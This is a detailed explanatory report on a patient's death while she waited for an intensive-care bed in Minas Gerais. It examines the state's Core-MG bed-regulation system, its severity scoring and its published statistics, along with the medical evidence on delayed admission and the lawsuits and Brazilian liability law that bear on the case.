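Hospitals in the south-east rarely send patients elsewhere for complex care. In early 2024 they handled 96.8% of such admissions for the region's residents, according to SES-MG. Two other towns with intensive-care units, Barbacena and São João del Rei, lie between Juiz de Fora and Oliveira. SES-MG's *Monitoramento PDR Micro Barbacena* (2024) lists 40 adult beds in Barbacena's district, and its *Monitoramento PDR Micro São João del Rei* lists 30 in São João del Rei's. In all, about 346 public adult intensive-care beds were nearer to Molina than the one she got.

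A poor connection between Core-MG and Juiz de Fora's own system could have hidden that city's beds, but 200 others would still have been visible. A low rank would better explain the distance, because higher-ranked patients from the same area would have taken the nearby beds first. A need for equipment or specialists that few hospitals have would also explain it better.

Staff may also have searched too small an area for too long. Agência Minas described in 2024 how regulation centres using SUSfácil looked for beds in hospitals across the patient's own region. If Core-MG's staff started the same way, they may have spent days searching the south-east before trying the rest of the state. Finding out when the Oliveira bed came free would test this. If it had been empty since 3 June, Molina didn't need a higher score to get it, because nobody else was taking it.

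Councillors in Juiz de Fora worried instead that staff in Belo Horizonte were now running the search. Câmara Municipal de Juiz de Fora's *Requerimento 004032/2026* (2026), a request for a public hearing, cites reports of delays since the change. It mentions the death of the woman from Mar de Espanha, but not Molina's. Neurological units like the one that woman needed are scarcer than general ones, so the two cases may have had different causes even though they happened in the same region at about the same time.

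### What a higher score could have changed

| Possible cause of delay | Would a higher score have helped? | How well it fits the known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank | Yes, if suitable beds opened and went to others | Well, since many beds probably opened nearby |
| No compatible bed | No, until one opened | Possible, if she needed an unusual combination of care |
| Refusals by hospitals | Perhaps a little, by making her case look more urgent | Possible, because her diagnosis was uncertain |
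| Missing or outdated data | Only if correcting the data also raised the score | Possible, two weeks after the switch to Core-MG |
| Transport | No | Could explain a delay after 6 June, but not the days before |

A shortage of beds and a low rank can both be to blame, because rank matters only when there are too few beds. The family's complaint could therefore be right even if, as the state says, transfers depend on available beds. To rebut the complaint, the state would have to show that no bed Molina could have used went to anyone else, or that everyone who got one needed it more.

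Even if no hospital had a free bed, the regulating doctor could have used *vaga zero* to transfer her, and a score of 10 might have prompted a doctor to consider it. A hospital in Juiz de Fora would then have had to treat her in an emergency room or a recovery area, which might still have been better equipped than where she was.

A much higher score would probably have brought her a bed sooner, though this does not show that she deserved a higher score. With so many units within reach, a patient near the top of the list should not normally wait four days, and the earlier queue calculation shows that moving up a priority group can cut a wait from days to hours. The main reason for doubt is that she may have needed a kind of care that few of those units offered. A small correction, say from 6.8 to 7.2, would have helped only if many patients had scores in between.

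### What septic shock and gallstones require

In septic shock, blood pressure falls very low because the body's reaction to an infection makes blood vessels widen and leak. Under the international definition adopted in 2016, patients have septic shock if they need drugs to maintain blood pressure despite receiving fluids and have a raised level of lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood when the body is under severe stress. More than 40% of patients who meet this definition die in hospital.

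Treatment has to begin before the patient reaches intensive care. Doctors give antibiotics, ideally within an hour, along with fluids and then drugs that tighten the blood vessels. A small hospital can often start all three, but it may struggle to adjust the drugs minute by minute and may lack dialysis or a long-term ventilator. If São João Nepomuceno's hospital gave Molina the right antibiotics early, the delay in finding a bed did her less harm than if she had also been waiting for basic treatment.

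Doctors must also remove or drain the source of the infection. If a gallstone is blocking the bile duct, antibiotics often fail until doctors relieve the blockage, usually with an instrument passed through the mouth into the duct or a drain through the skin. An infected gallbladder may need surgery or a drain. An intensive-care unit without staff who can do these procedures could support her organs but would leave the infection in place.

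If she had an infected bile duct on 2 or 3 June, an ordinary bed in a hospital that could drain it might have prevented the shock and saved her without intensive care. A system that ranks patients by organ failure would have given her little priority at that stage, when treatment had the best chance of working. Healthy young adults can also keep their blood pressure close to normal until shortly before they collapse, which makes this stage easy to miss.

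Gallstones can also inflame the pancreas. Severe inflammation there can cause organ failure that looks like sepsis even without an infection, and often no blockage is left to relieve. In that case, an earlier bed would have meant better support but not a quick cure.

If Molina had botulism, early recognition and reliable breathing support could have improved her chances a great deal. Most patients survive if they get antitoxin and breathing support. They may need a ventilator for weeks, because antitoxin prevents further damage but does not reverse paralysis that has already set in.

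If she had botulism, septic shock would probably have been a complication, since a patient who cannot swallow or cough properly may inhale saliva or food and develop pneumonia. Botulism can also begin with nausea and abdominal pain, which doctors could mistake for a gallbladder problem. The most harmful delay might then have been in suspecting botulism and obtaining antitoxin, and a severity score based on a gallstone diagnosis would have had little effect on that delay.

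### What studies of delayed admission have found

The clearest Brazilian estimate comes from a university hospital in Londrina, in the southern state of Paraná. *Impact of delayed admission to intensive care units on mortality* (Cardoso, Grion and colleagues, 2011) followed 401 adults who entered the hospital's 17-bed unit during 2005. The unit was 97% full on average, and 276 of the patients had to wait for a bed, half of them for about 18 hours or longer.

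After adjusting for organ failure, the researchers found that each hour of waiting was associated with a 1.5% higher rate of death in intensive care. Compounded, the rate is about 43% higher after a day, with a plausible range of 15% to 73%, and roughly double after two days. The next table applies the 1.5% to two invented patients, one with a 20% risk of dying if she gets a bed immediately and one with a 40% risk. This assumes that waiting itself causes the extra deaths.

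| Risk of death with no wait | After 24 hours | After 48 hours | Share of deaths after 48 hours caused by the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 37% | 45% |
| 40% | 52% | 65% | 38% |

A two-day wait would kill 17 of every 100 patients like these in the first row and 25 in the second. But any one patient who died after such a wait would more likely than not have died even without the delay. The researchers' own estimate is similar, with delay accounting for about 30% of the risk of death among those who waited (range 11% to 45%).

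Molina's case differs from the cases behind these numbers. Cardoso and colleagues excluded patients from other hospitals, patients who waited more than 72 hours, and patients who left or died within 24 hours of reaching the unit. At least the first and last of these exclusions would have applied to her. The longest wait they analysed was 67 hours, so it would be wrong to extend the hourly rate to five days.

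The study's patients also waited in better conditions than she probably did. More than half were already on ventilators and drugs for blood pressure, and intensive-care doctors advised the ward staff. The 1.5% therefore measures the advantage of an intensive-care unit over a ward in the same university hospital. In a town with no unit, each hour of waiting may do more harm.

A second Brazilian study deals with people who, like Molina's relatives, went to court. *Prioritization of ICU beds with renal replacement therapy support by court order* covers patients in one metropolitan area who sought intensive-care beds with dialysis. About 41% of the requests failed. Of the patients who never got such a bed, 82% died, compared with 58% of those who did. Among top-priority patients who never got one, 98% died.

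Those differences overstate how much a bed helps, because patients had to survive the wait to get one, and anyone who died on the first day of waiting was counted in the group without a bed. The deaths in that group therefore include people who died before they could get a bed as well as people who died for lack of one. Still, 98% is close to the expected mortality among patients who need organ support and don't get it.

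Doctors' choices can bias such studies in either direction. If they rush the sickest patients into intensive care, the people left waiting are healthier, and waiting looks safer than it is. But very sick patients may also wait longer, because they need rarer equipment or hospital staff doubt they will recover, which makes waiting look more dangerous than it is. In Londrina, 25% of the delayed patients had chronic illnesses, compared with 10% of those admitted at once, and sepsis was also more common among the delayed patients. The hospital generally assigned beds in order of arrival, which limits this bias but doesn't remove it.

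The Londrina study may also understate the harm in other ways. It leaves out patients who died before reaching the unit. The researchers also say they took the organ-failure score on the first day in intensive care. If they used that score in their main calculation, they treated damage that happened during the wait as though it had been there before the wait began.

Larger studies elsewhere mostly link delay to higher mortality. *The association of duration of boarding in the emergency room* cites American research on more than 50,000 patients in about 120 units, which found higher mortality among those delayed by more than six hours. Only 2% of the patients waited that long, so that group may have been unusual in other ways. A review that pooled the available studies, *Delayed Admission to the Intensive Care Unit and Mortality*, also found higher mortality among delayed patients but rated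 the evidence as low quality. It recommends starting intensive treatment wherever the patient is waiting, as well as adding beds.

Earlier intensive care would therefore probably have improved Molina's chances, but it is much less certain that she would have lived. She died within hours of arriving, which suggests that her organs were already failing badly when she left São João Nepomuceno. Even a bed one day sooner might have come too late. A bed on 3 or 4 June would have given doctors time to find and treat the source of the infection, or to realise that their diagnosis was wrong.

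### Records that would answer both questions

The state and the two hospitals should hold most of the evidence:

- **The log of her scores.** It should show when she was at 6.8 and what her score was before and after.
- **The patients placed ahead of her.** An anonymised list of everyone who got a bed she could have used would show their scores, their needs and whether they were already in the same hospital.
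- **Bed offers and refusals.** The times and reasons would separate a shortage from a poor search. Flight records would add any delay in transport.
- **Her medical chart.** The most useful entries are the times of her first antibiotic, her first drug for blood pressure and any breathing support. Scans of her bile ducts and blood cultures could identify the source of the infection. If doctors suspected botulism, there should also be test results and a report to the health authorities, which Brazilian rules require as soon as a case is suspected.

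## What the figures and complaints show about Core-MG

None of those records is public. The public evidence consists of a few totals and averages that the state released in June 2026 and complaints from people who work with the system. The state's figures look good, but they combine all patients, only a small minority of whom need intensive care.

| Measure | Under SUSfácil | Under Core-MG | Date published |
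|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per day, first days | 2,562 | 3,013 | 2 June |
| Admissions arranged per day, first days | 1,929 | 2,047 | 2 June |
| Requests per day, first month | About 2,500 | About 4,500 | 19 June |
| Deaths, first month | Not given | 36% fewer than a year earlier | 19 June |
| Average time in the regulation queue, first month | 2 hours 45 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 24 June |

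### More requests, and a smaller share admitted

In the first days, requests grew almost three times as fast as admissions. The share of requests that led to an admission fell from 75% under SUSfácil to 68% under Core-MG, and the number of requests that did not lead to one rose from 633 a day to 966. Some of these patients will have recovered or died, and others were probably still waiting when the state did its count.

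Agência Minas reports that the figures also include patients carried over from SUSfácil, but it doesn't make clear whether this applies to the requests or only to the admissions. Core-MG arranged 118 more admissions a day than SUSfácil had, or about 1,650 over its first two weeks. If more than 1,650 of the people admitted were already waiting when the state switched systems, admissions of new patients fell. If the state also counted the carried-over patients as new requests, part of the rise in requests came from moving the old queue into the new program.

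The figure for the whole month is harder to explain, because the number of people who need a hospital bed does not grow by 80% in a few weeks, even in respiratory virus season. Staff new to the system may have entered some patients twice or resent requests that seemed stuck. Core-MG may also count requests that SUSfácil did not. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* describes Core-MG as organising appointments, tests and operations as well as admissions, although the state's articles in June mention only admissions and transfers.

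The baseline of 2,500 requests a day is also doubtful. The state had earlier reported more than 1.3 million requests for 2023, or about 3,560 a day. Renan Guimarães, the undersecretary responsible for access to health services, told Agência Minas that SUSfácil had handled more than 1.1 million patients in 2024, or about 3,000 a day. Compared with the 2023 average, 4,500 requests a day is a 26% rise, and the 3,013 of the first days is a fall. The state has not explained the difference, though it may have left some types of request out of the newer comparison or chosen a quiet period as its baseline.

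It is also unclear how many people got a bed. On 19 June, Agência Minas wrote that Core-MG had followed and regulated the admission of more than 120,000 people in its first month. That would be nearly 3,900 admissions a day, almost twice the rate of the first days. Five days later, Agência Minas wrote only that Core-MG had followed more than 120,000 patients.

The second version fits the other numbers better. Two weeks at 3,013 requests a day and 17 days at 4,500 add up to about 119,000 requests, so the 120,000 are probably people whose requests entered the system, whether or not they got a bed. The state has not published admissions for the full month. If admissions stayed at 2,047 a day while requests rose to 4,500, fewer than half of the requests led to an admission.

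### How long patients waited

Fábio Baccheretti, the health secretary, presented the fall in queue time to the state assembly on 23 June. The 45% figure is correct for a fall from 2 hours 45 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes, but it is unclear what the state was timing.

In March, Agência Minas said the reform aimed to shorten waits for admission and specialist care. On 19 June it reported that the average wait for admission had fallen, but gave no number. The 90-minute figure that followed on 24 June was for time in the "regulation queue". Core-MG records the wait for regulation separately from the time a receiving hospital spends considering the patient, so the 90 minutes may end when a regulating doctor has dealt with the request. The patient could still wait days for a hospital to accept them and for an ambulance to arrive.

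Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, supports this reading. The average number of people in a queue equals the rate at which they join multiplied by the average time they spend in it. At 4,500 requests a day and an hour and a half each, about 280 people would be in the queue at any moment, which is very few for a state of 21 million. In 2023 the state received about 217 requests a day for intensive care alone. If those patients waited an average of just one day for a bed, they would make up more than three-quarters of the queue.

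The same rule gives a queue of about 290 people under SUSfácil, when fewer requests came in but each took longer, so the queue stayed about the same length. If the extra requests were genuine, this is an achievement, because the regulating doctors did 80% more work without falling behind. Additional doctors and more complete forms could have made this possible.

Duplicate or mistaken requests that staff closed at once could explain the lower average just as well. If 2,500 requests a day still took 2 hours 45 minutes and the other 2,000 took almost no time, the average would be about 1 hour 32 minutes, almost the same as the state's figure, but no patient would have waited any less. The state could rule this out by publishing the average again with duplicates removed.

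Even if the average wait really fell, patients like Molina might not have waited less, because requests for intensive care made up only about 6% of the total in 2023. In this invented example, the wait for intensive care gets longer while the overall average drops by as much as the state reported.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Wait under the old system | Wait under the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
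| Intensive care | 6% | 14 hours 30 minutes | 17 hours |
| Everything else | 94% | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Average | | 2 hours 45 minutes | About 1 hour 30 minutes |

Averages of this kind also tend to leave out people still waiting on the day of the count, because their full wait is not yet known. In a system's first month, these are disproportionately the patients with the longest waits.

### Whose deaths the state counted

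The 36% fall in deaths is the state's most impressive figure and the one it has explained least. Agência Minas compared Core-MG's first month with the same period of 2025, but did not give the number of deaths in either period or say whether it counted deaths in the queue, deaths after a transfer, or both.

Molina died within hours of reaching intensive care in Oliveira, so a count of deaths in the queue would leave her out, even though her family blames the wait. That count could also fall without anyone living longer, if the new system moved more patients into hospital beds shortly before they died.

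The change of software could also have affected the count. A death appears in the data only if someone at the hospital records it, and staff who were still learning the system may have closed some requests under another heading or left them open. The state has not said whether it checked its figures against death certificates.

If the figures for deaths and requests cover the same patients, deaths per request fell by almost two-thirds in a year. New bed-allocation software is unlikely to have caused that alone. Extra requests could account for much of the drop in this rate if most were duplicates or for patients in little danger, but they would not explain why the number of deaths also fell.

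Some of the fall may be real but have causes other than Core-MG. The respiratory season may have been worse in 2025. The state says that every municipality has had ambulance cover since December 2025 and that new regional hospitals were due to add more than 1,100 beds. Any such improvement between the two years would look like an effect of Core-MG in the comparison.

State prosecutors could not check the reported fall in deaths. At the assembly hearing on 1 July, twelve days after the state announced the fall, they said they had no access to some indicators, including the number of patients who had died while waiting for a hospital place. The health department must have had two counts to calculate a percentage. Either it counted something other than deaths in the queue, or it had the numbers the prosecutors wanted and had not made them available. The state's published summary of Baccheretti's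 presentation on 23 June repeats the figures for requests and queue time but omits the one for deaths.

### The hearing of 1 July

The assembly's human rights committee held the hearing about six weeks after the launch, at the request of the state deputy Bella Gonçalves. This table lists the main complaints and the answers that *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* attributes to Poliana Lopes, the deputy health secretary.

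| Complaint | Who made it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without documents are hard to register | Prosecutors | The system allows it, and the department will look into the reports |
| Data on what hospitals can treat are inconsistent | Prosecutors | None reported |
| Patients have gone to hospitals that could not treat them | Airton Carlos da Silva, regulating doctor | None reported |
| Regulating doctors had no part in the design and too little training | Silva | None reported |
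| The launch was too fast | Silva and the State Health Council | None reported |
| The department presented no tests showing the system was safe | Gonçalves | None reported |
| The R$23 million investment needs review | Health workers' union | None reported |

The article also mentions the government's general assurance that it would make adjustments where necessary. Lopes may have answered more of the complaints than a short news report could include.

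Silva is probably the best-placed of these witnesses because he knows both systems, though he may be attached to the one he ran. He said patients had already been transferred to unsuitable hospitals, while the prosecutor, Pontes, said only that wrong hospital data could lead to such transfers.

Neither of them is reported as saying how often it happened. With 120,000 patients in the first month, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 120 alarming stories, and a committee might not at first notice the difference if the rate were ten times higher. Their evidence makes it likely that these faults existed, but to judge whether Core-MG made more such mistakes than SUSfácil, the committee would have needed the number of failed transfers under each.

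Silva's complaint was about training in the new tool. SES-MG said in early June that it offered courses and manuals, but it did not say how many regulating doctors had taken a course before the launch. The state can also point to the doctors it recruited. *Resultado 1a Etapa Habilitados PSI 60 2025* (2026), the first results of SES-MG's internal selection of doctors for the centre, lists each candidate's experience in intensive care and emergency medicine. Doctors with this experience should recognise a patient in danger, but they may still not know which results the software uses or how old those results are.

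The complaint that the state consulted too little is only partly fair. SES-MG's *Pauta CIB Abril* (2026), the April agenda of the commission where the state and its municipalities negotiate health policy, includes rules for managing access to Core-MG. The department was due to present the system to the same commission on 17 June, according to SES-MG's *330ª Reunião Ordinária da CIB-SUS/MG* (2026). Municipal representatives therefore had a formal chance to raise objections a month before the launch. The doctors who would use the screens every day needed a different kind of consultation, which Silva says they did not get.

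The State Health Council made the most useful proposal, which was to start in regions with less demand. The state instead switched every region to Core-MG on 19 May, and lost its best chance to find out whether it worked better than SUSfácil. A gradual launch would have limited the damage from early faults and kept some regions on SUSfácil. The state could then have compared waits and deaths under the two systems in the same virus season, with much less doubt about what caused any difference. One drawback is that a patient moving between regions might have needed an entry in both programs.

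*Audiência debate impactos do novo sistema de regulação da saúde* attributes the R$23 million figure to the request for the hearing, which gave it as the approximate cost of the software. The union spoke more broadly of investment in setting up Core-MG, so the sum may or may not include staff and equipment. It is about R$1.10 per resident of the state, and small compared with what the state spent on aircraft. Whether it was good value depends on what the state bought, which the union wanted the state audit court to examine.

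Lopes also listed improvements in the wider health service, including 30% more intensive-care beds in recent years and 1.1 million planned operations. These bear on whether the government has neglected hospitals, but they do not address complaints about bad data or hurried training. The extra beds also weaken the state's case for the software, because they could explain any fall in deaths. Her one real concession was that mid-level staff had at times done work related to regulation.

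### Why some hospital staff like it

Valadares and Teixeira, the bed-management staff at Hospital e Maternidade Therezinha de Jesus in Juiz de Fora, praised the attached test results. Valadares also told Agência Minas that Core-MG had made registering patients safer and the process faster and more transparent.

The state's news service chose these witnesses and had no reason to look for unhappy ones, but their remarks are plausible. Both were talking partly about the quality of the information that staff enter, and both work in a hospital that takes patients from elsewhere. Doctors there used to receive thin reports and now get fuller ones with the tests attached. Staff at a small-town hospital do the extra typing and then wait for an answer, so Core-MG could easily be an improvement for the receiving hospital and a burden for the small-town one.

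Core-MG's critics came from both left and right, though political interests may have influenced their complaints, since Minas Gerais was due to elect a governor in October. Gonçalves belongs to the left-wing Workers' Party, and Carlos Alberto de Mello, the Juiz de Fora councillor who requested a local hearing, belongs to the right-wing Liberal Party. His request, which the city council approved on 17 June, cites concerns from health workers, municipal managers, patients and families.

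### Seven hundred patients outside the normal flow

The critics' most specific number comes from Juiz de Fora, which was suing the state over the new system. Its health secretary, Jonathan Ferreira Tomaz, said the city had received more than 700 people "in recent days" through what he called parallel regulation, outside the flow that the city monitors. *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* reported this on 10 June, three weeks after the launch. That is more than 30 people a day if the count began at the launch, or more than 100 a day if it covers only a week.

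Patients were presumably normally referred through Juiz de Fora's own regulation centre, which Agência Minas listed before the change. They could have bypassed it in two ways. The state's team in Belo Horizonte may have sent them straight to hospitals in Juiz de Fora without involving the municipal centre, as the term "parallel regulation" suggests. Or patients may have given up on the queue and gone to the city on their own, or small hospitals may have sent them. The city's data also refer to "spontaneous demand", which fits people turning up unannounced.

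In the first case, Core-MG was finding beds for people and the city was objecting to losing control. In the second, people were going around a system that had failed them. Tomaz is not reported to have given a figure for an ordinary month either, and some patients always arrive at a regional hospital centre without a referral. The figure of 700 is therefore good evidence of a change in how people reached the city, but only weak evidence of how much harm that change did.

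If many of the 700 came on their own, the state's figures would look better than they should. A patient whose family drives her to an emergency room in Juiz de Fora drops out of the queue, and if she dies there, her death may never count against Core-MG. She also takes up staff time and perhaps a bed that a patient in the official queue could have used. The period Tomaz described probably overlaps Molina's time in hospital, so some of these arrivals may have filled beds near her.

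At the same time, the city complained that the state was sending local patients too far away. Its chief lawyer, Marcus Motta, said that distance made it harder for families to visit and hindered recovery. This complaint and the city's objection to receiving too many outsiders could both be true if unscheduled arrivals filled its hospitals and the centre in Belo Horizonte then had to look further away for beds for everyone else.

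The state could test the complaint about distance fairly easily. Hospitals in the south-east used to handle nearly all complex admissions for the region's residents, and a clear fall in that share after May 2026 would support the city. The state did not answer questions from the news site Acessa.com about the faults, the data migration and the effect on the region's beds. Its legal office said only that it does not comment on court cases.

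### From July to December

Municipalities had also been unhappy with the old system. Before the switch, Agência Minas reported that revising the regulation centres was one of their main demands. In June, at least around Passos, the complaints began to include transfers to distant cities.

On the afternoon of the assembly hearing, the state's undersecretary, Guimarães, was in Passos to meet mayors, municipal health secretaries and hospital representatives. Folha da Manhã reported that the regional association of municipalities had called the meeting because of many complaints, and that the mayors gave the state a written list of demands.

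Core-MG seems to have had some effect. In late August, Folha da Manhã asked four municipalities in the area (Passos, São Sebastião do Paraíso, Alpinópolis and São José da Barra) how the system was working. They reported progress, mainly in communication with the centre in Belo Horizonte. However, patients who were seriously ill, had orthopaedic problems or needed complex treatment still faced long waits. The municipalities also mentioned crowded hospitals.

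This pattern suggests that the early trouble had at least two causes, poor communication and full hospitals. A new central office can fix poor communication in a few months, and apparently did, but it can't relieve full hospitals that quickly. Orthopaedics was already in heavy demand under SUSfácil, with 102,396 requests in 2024. The continuing delays for seriously ill patients are more worrying, because a system that ranks by severity is supposed to move those patients first. They may have been waiting for scarce equipment or specialists, in which case a better ranking would not have helped them much.

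The survey is small and covers a different part of the state from where Molina fell ill, but it is the latest detailed account of how Core-MG was performing. The state does not appear to have published newer figures on waits or deaths between late June and early December 2026. Brazilian law bars most government publicity in the three months before an election, which may explain the lack of new figures until October but not since then.

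There is also no public sign that the audit court has taken up the union's request, or that anyone outside the department has tested the software. The department said at the launch that it would keep making adjustments, but it has not published a list of them. Such a list would matter to Molina's family if the changes included the scoring, because running her data through the current version may not produce the score that the June version should have given her.

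## The court actions and what the law requires

A judge can order the state health department to hand over records that prosecutors and reporters have not obtained. There is no public sign that any court is examining how Core-MG ranked Molina. Coverage of her death or of the region's hospitals mentions several legal actions that are easy to confuse.

| Action | Date | What the claimant wants | Known result |
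|---|---|---|---|
| Molina's relatives, urgent request | Early June 2026, before the transfer | An order forcing the transfer | Not reported |
| Molina's relatives, suit over her death | One outlet reports it, without a date | Not stated | No filing identified |
| City of Juiz de Fora against the state | 9 June 2026 | Orderly bed regulation and an inquiry into Core-MG's effects | No ruling reported |
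| State prosecutors against Juiz de Fora | 23 November 2026 | Regular payments to hospitals | None reported |

### What Molina's family has filed

Of the court actions, only the urgent request is well supported. Gizmodo reports it and mentions no later suit. A request of this kind normally lapses when the patient dies, and the judge closes the case without deciding whether the state was at fault. Even if a judge granted the order, that would not mean the judge had found the 6.8 to be wrong.

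The closed file could still be very useful. It may contain a report from Molina's bedside doctor explaining why she needed intensive care, and perhaps an answer from the regulation centre about her place in the queue. Both would date from the days when she was waiting, before anyone had to explain her death. The file would also show whether a judge set a deadline and whether the state met it.

The evidence for a second suit is weak. IBTimes UK reports one without naming a court or a defendant, and probably confused the urgent request with a suit over the death.

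No press report up to early December 2026 identifies a filing for damages. One may still exist, because reporters don't cover every case and a judge can seal a file that contains medical details. Claims against Brazilian public bodies generally expire after five years, so the family could sue until June 2031.

### Juiz de Fora's case against the state

The city of Juiz de Fora filed a public civil action, a type of suit that lets public bodies and some associations defend the interests of a whole group. According to *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado*, the city wants the state to act immediately to restore proper bed regulation and make it more predictable for health managers and safer for patients. It also wants an inquiry into the administrative, clinical and financial effects of the switch to Core-MG.

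The reported demands do not include a return to SUSfácil or publication of the scoring rules, so the city could win without anyone learning how Core-MG produced the score of 6.8. An inquiry into clinical effects might come closer to explaining it if the judge let an expert compare the severity scores with patients' outcomes.

The city filed in Belo Horizonte, the state capital. The city's chief lawyer, Marcus Motta, said the law requires this when the effects are statewide. The state attorney's office said it would respond in the case file if the court summoned it. Under a 1992 law, a judge in a public civil action normally has to give the government 72 hours to respond before granting an urgent order.

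There is no report of an urgent or final ruling in the six months since. The judge may have refused the urgent measures, or granted some of them without press coverage. A final judgment could take years. *STJ mantém decisão que obriga Estado a implantar Samu* (2026) reported in November 2026 on another public civil action over emergency care in Minas Gerais. State prosecutors filed that case in November 2020 to make the state set up an ambulance service in Viçosa and organise emergency care for a region of about 700,000 people. They won, and the state's appeal court upheld the judgment in September 2025. The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, then blocked a further appeal. The state must also pay R$100,000 in collective damages.

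The Viçosa case shows that courts will order Minas Gerais to reorganise its emergency care. But in Viçosa the state had failed to provide a service, which is fairly easy to prove. Juiz de Fora has to show that an existing service works worse than the one it replaced, and the state holds most of the data.

The judge could also try to get the two sides to agree on repairs. In the earlier suit over Juiz de Fora's unfinished regional hospital, TJMG's agreement provides for a plan of gradual improvements and a timetable, with specialist judges attending hearings and giving non-binding opinions. This would suit faults that take months to fix, such as wrong hospital data or poor links between state and municipal systems, but would do little for a patient who needs a bed immediately.

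The outcome could affect Molina's relatives even though they are not parties. Under Brazil's rules on collective suits, a favourable judgment can benefit individual victims and their successors, who then have to prove their own losses. If the city loses, the relatives can still sue separately. A general finding that the switch disrupted regulation would help them, but they would still have to show that it delayed Molina's transfer.

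### Two disputes about Juiz de Fora's own money

State prosecutors made a formal recommendation to Juiz de Fora in June 2026, and the city revoked a decree, but neither concerned Core-MG. According to *Juiz de Fora revoga decreto que transferia gestão financeira da Saúde* (Oliveira, 2026), the decree had moved control of the city's health spending to its finance department. Prosecutors argued that this could break SUS rules, which leave such spending to the health department. The city reversed the change on 18 June, with effect from 8 May.

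The prosecutors' suit of 23 November is also about money. Lima (2026), in *Com dívida de R$ 43,4 milhões e crise nos hospitais do SUS*, reports that they sued the city to make it pass on federal and state funds to private hospitals that treat SUS patients. The debt is R$43.4 million, according to the headline. Hospitals had already partly stopped work, and the prosecutors want to prevent further stoppages in a network that serves 94 municipalities.

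The payment dispute weakens the city's position against the state. Juiz de Fora blames Core-MG for overloading its hospitals, but a hospital that is not being paid may also close beds or refuse patients. Lima describes months of negotiations before the suit but does not show that late payments had reduced the number of beds by early June. If they had, the city's finances could explain part of Molina's wait, and the state would have good reason to raise this in its defence.

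### What a claim for damages would have to prove

Article 196 of Brazil's constitution makes health a right of everyone and a duty of the state. This doesn't entitle every bereaved family to compensation, because patients die even in well-run hospital systems. Article 37 sets the rule on compensation. It makes public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, liable for harm their agents cause while doing their jobs.

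This liability is strict for a harmful act, so the family would need to prove the harm, the act and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The harm is clear, and close relatives can claim for their own grief. The dispute would be about the act and the causal link.

Liability is harder to establish when the state failed to act. Brazilian courts have traditionally required proof that the service was at fault, meaning that it didn't work, worked badly or worked too late. The Supreme Court has relaxed this requirement where the state had a specific duty to protect a particular person. In 2016 it held the state liable for a prisoner's death on that basis, while accepting that the state is not liable if it could not have prevented the death.

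Molina's family could describe what happened in either way:

| | Wrong score | Bed that came too late |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Harmful act | Failure to act |
| Need to prove fault? | No | Usually, unless the state had a specific duty to her |
| Hardest point for the family | That the score was wrong and a correct one would have brought a bed sooner | That the state could and should have found a bed sooner |
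| Likely defence | A doctor reviewed the request and the ranking was right | Every compatible bed was full |

The first version matches what Furtado told MG1 and doesn't require the family to prove fault, but it depends on records that the state controls. The second needs much less evidence about the software. The family could argue that the state acquired a specific duty to Molina when it registered her request, because it then knew who she was and what her doctors wanted for her. The state would answer that thousands of patients were in the same position and that being in a queue doesn't guarantee a bed.

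The family can argue both. Even if an expert found the 6.8 to be correct, the family could still say that someone with a 6.8 should not have waited days when hundreds of intensive-care beds were closer than Oliveira.

The state could also argue that public money is limited and that judges shouldn't decide how to spend it. CIJMG tells judges to intervene in the executive's work only when the executive has acted unlawfully or illegitimately. A judge deciding on damages would need much the same information about beds and the queue as one deciding on an urgent transfer, but would have far more time to obtain it.

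### Families who have won over delayed transfers

Two awards the regional press reported in 2026 suggest that a family can win without mentioning an algorithm. Tribuna de Minas' *Mulher espera quase um mês por transferência para colocar marcapasso* describes a woman who waited almost a month for a transfer to a hospital that could fit a pacemaker. Her condition worsened and she died. The court considered the lack of proper treatment decisive and awarded her widower R$100,000.

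The other patient had leukaemia. A court had ordered her transfer, but she died in a walk-in emergency unit before she was moved, according to Tribuna de Minas' *Justiça determina indenização de R$ 140 mil a filhos de mulher* (2026). Her children are to receive R$140,000. Oliveira's *Filhos de paciente com leucemia que morreu à espera de transferência* (2026) reports that the state and a municipality must both pay in what appears to be the same case.

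| | Pacemaker patient | Leukaemia patient | Molina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Almost a month | Not given | About five days, by the family's account |
| Treatment she needed | A pacemaker | Leukaemia treatment | Intensive care, with the cause of illness uncertain |
| Court order before death | Not mentioned | Yes | Requested, result unknown |
| Reached a suitable hospital | Apparently not | No | Yes, hours before she died |
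| Compensation | R$100,000 | R$140,000 | None reported |

The pacemaker case was easier to prove than Molina's would be. A pacemaker is a standard treatment for a heart that beats too slowly, and a month is a long time to wait for one. A judge could easily conclude that the delay killed the patient. Molina's wait was much shorter, and her doctors did not know what was causing her illness.

The leukaemia case could be a closer match if a judge had ordered Molina's transfer and the state missed the deadline. An order requires the government to act for a named patient, so the government can hardly argue that it had no specific duty to her. The result of the urgent request is therefore one of the most important unknowns in any claim for damages.

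### Compensation for a lost chance

Even with the full medical chart, an expert may be unable to say whether an earlier bed would have saved Molina. Brazilian courts address this through the doctrine of *perda de uma chance* (loss of a chance). Under it, the family would have to prove that the state deprived her of a real and serious chance of survival, but not that she would have lived.

The Superior Court of Justice applied the idea to medicine in 2012, in a case about a woman whose doctor had treated her breast cancer badly. It held that the doctor had to pay for the lost chance rather than the death itself, so the compensation had to be lower. Judges usually decide on a sum that seems fair instead of calculating it from mortality statistics, so awards are hard to predict.

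The invented patient used earlier to explain delayed admission shows how much the method can matter. Her risk of dying is 20% if she gets a bed immediately and 37% if she waits two days. Suppose she waits two days and dies, and full compensation for her death would be R$100,000.

| Method | Share of full compensation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only if the delay more likely than not caused the death | None | R$0 |
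| Pay for the fall in her chance of survival | 17% | R$17,000 |
| Pay for the probability that the delay caused her death | 46% | R$46,000 |

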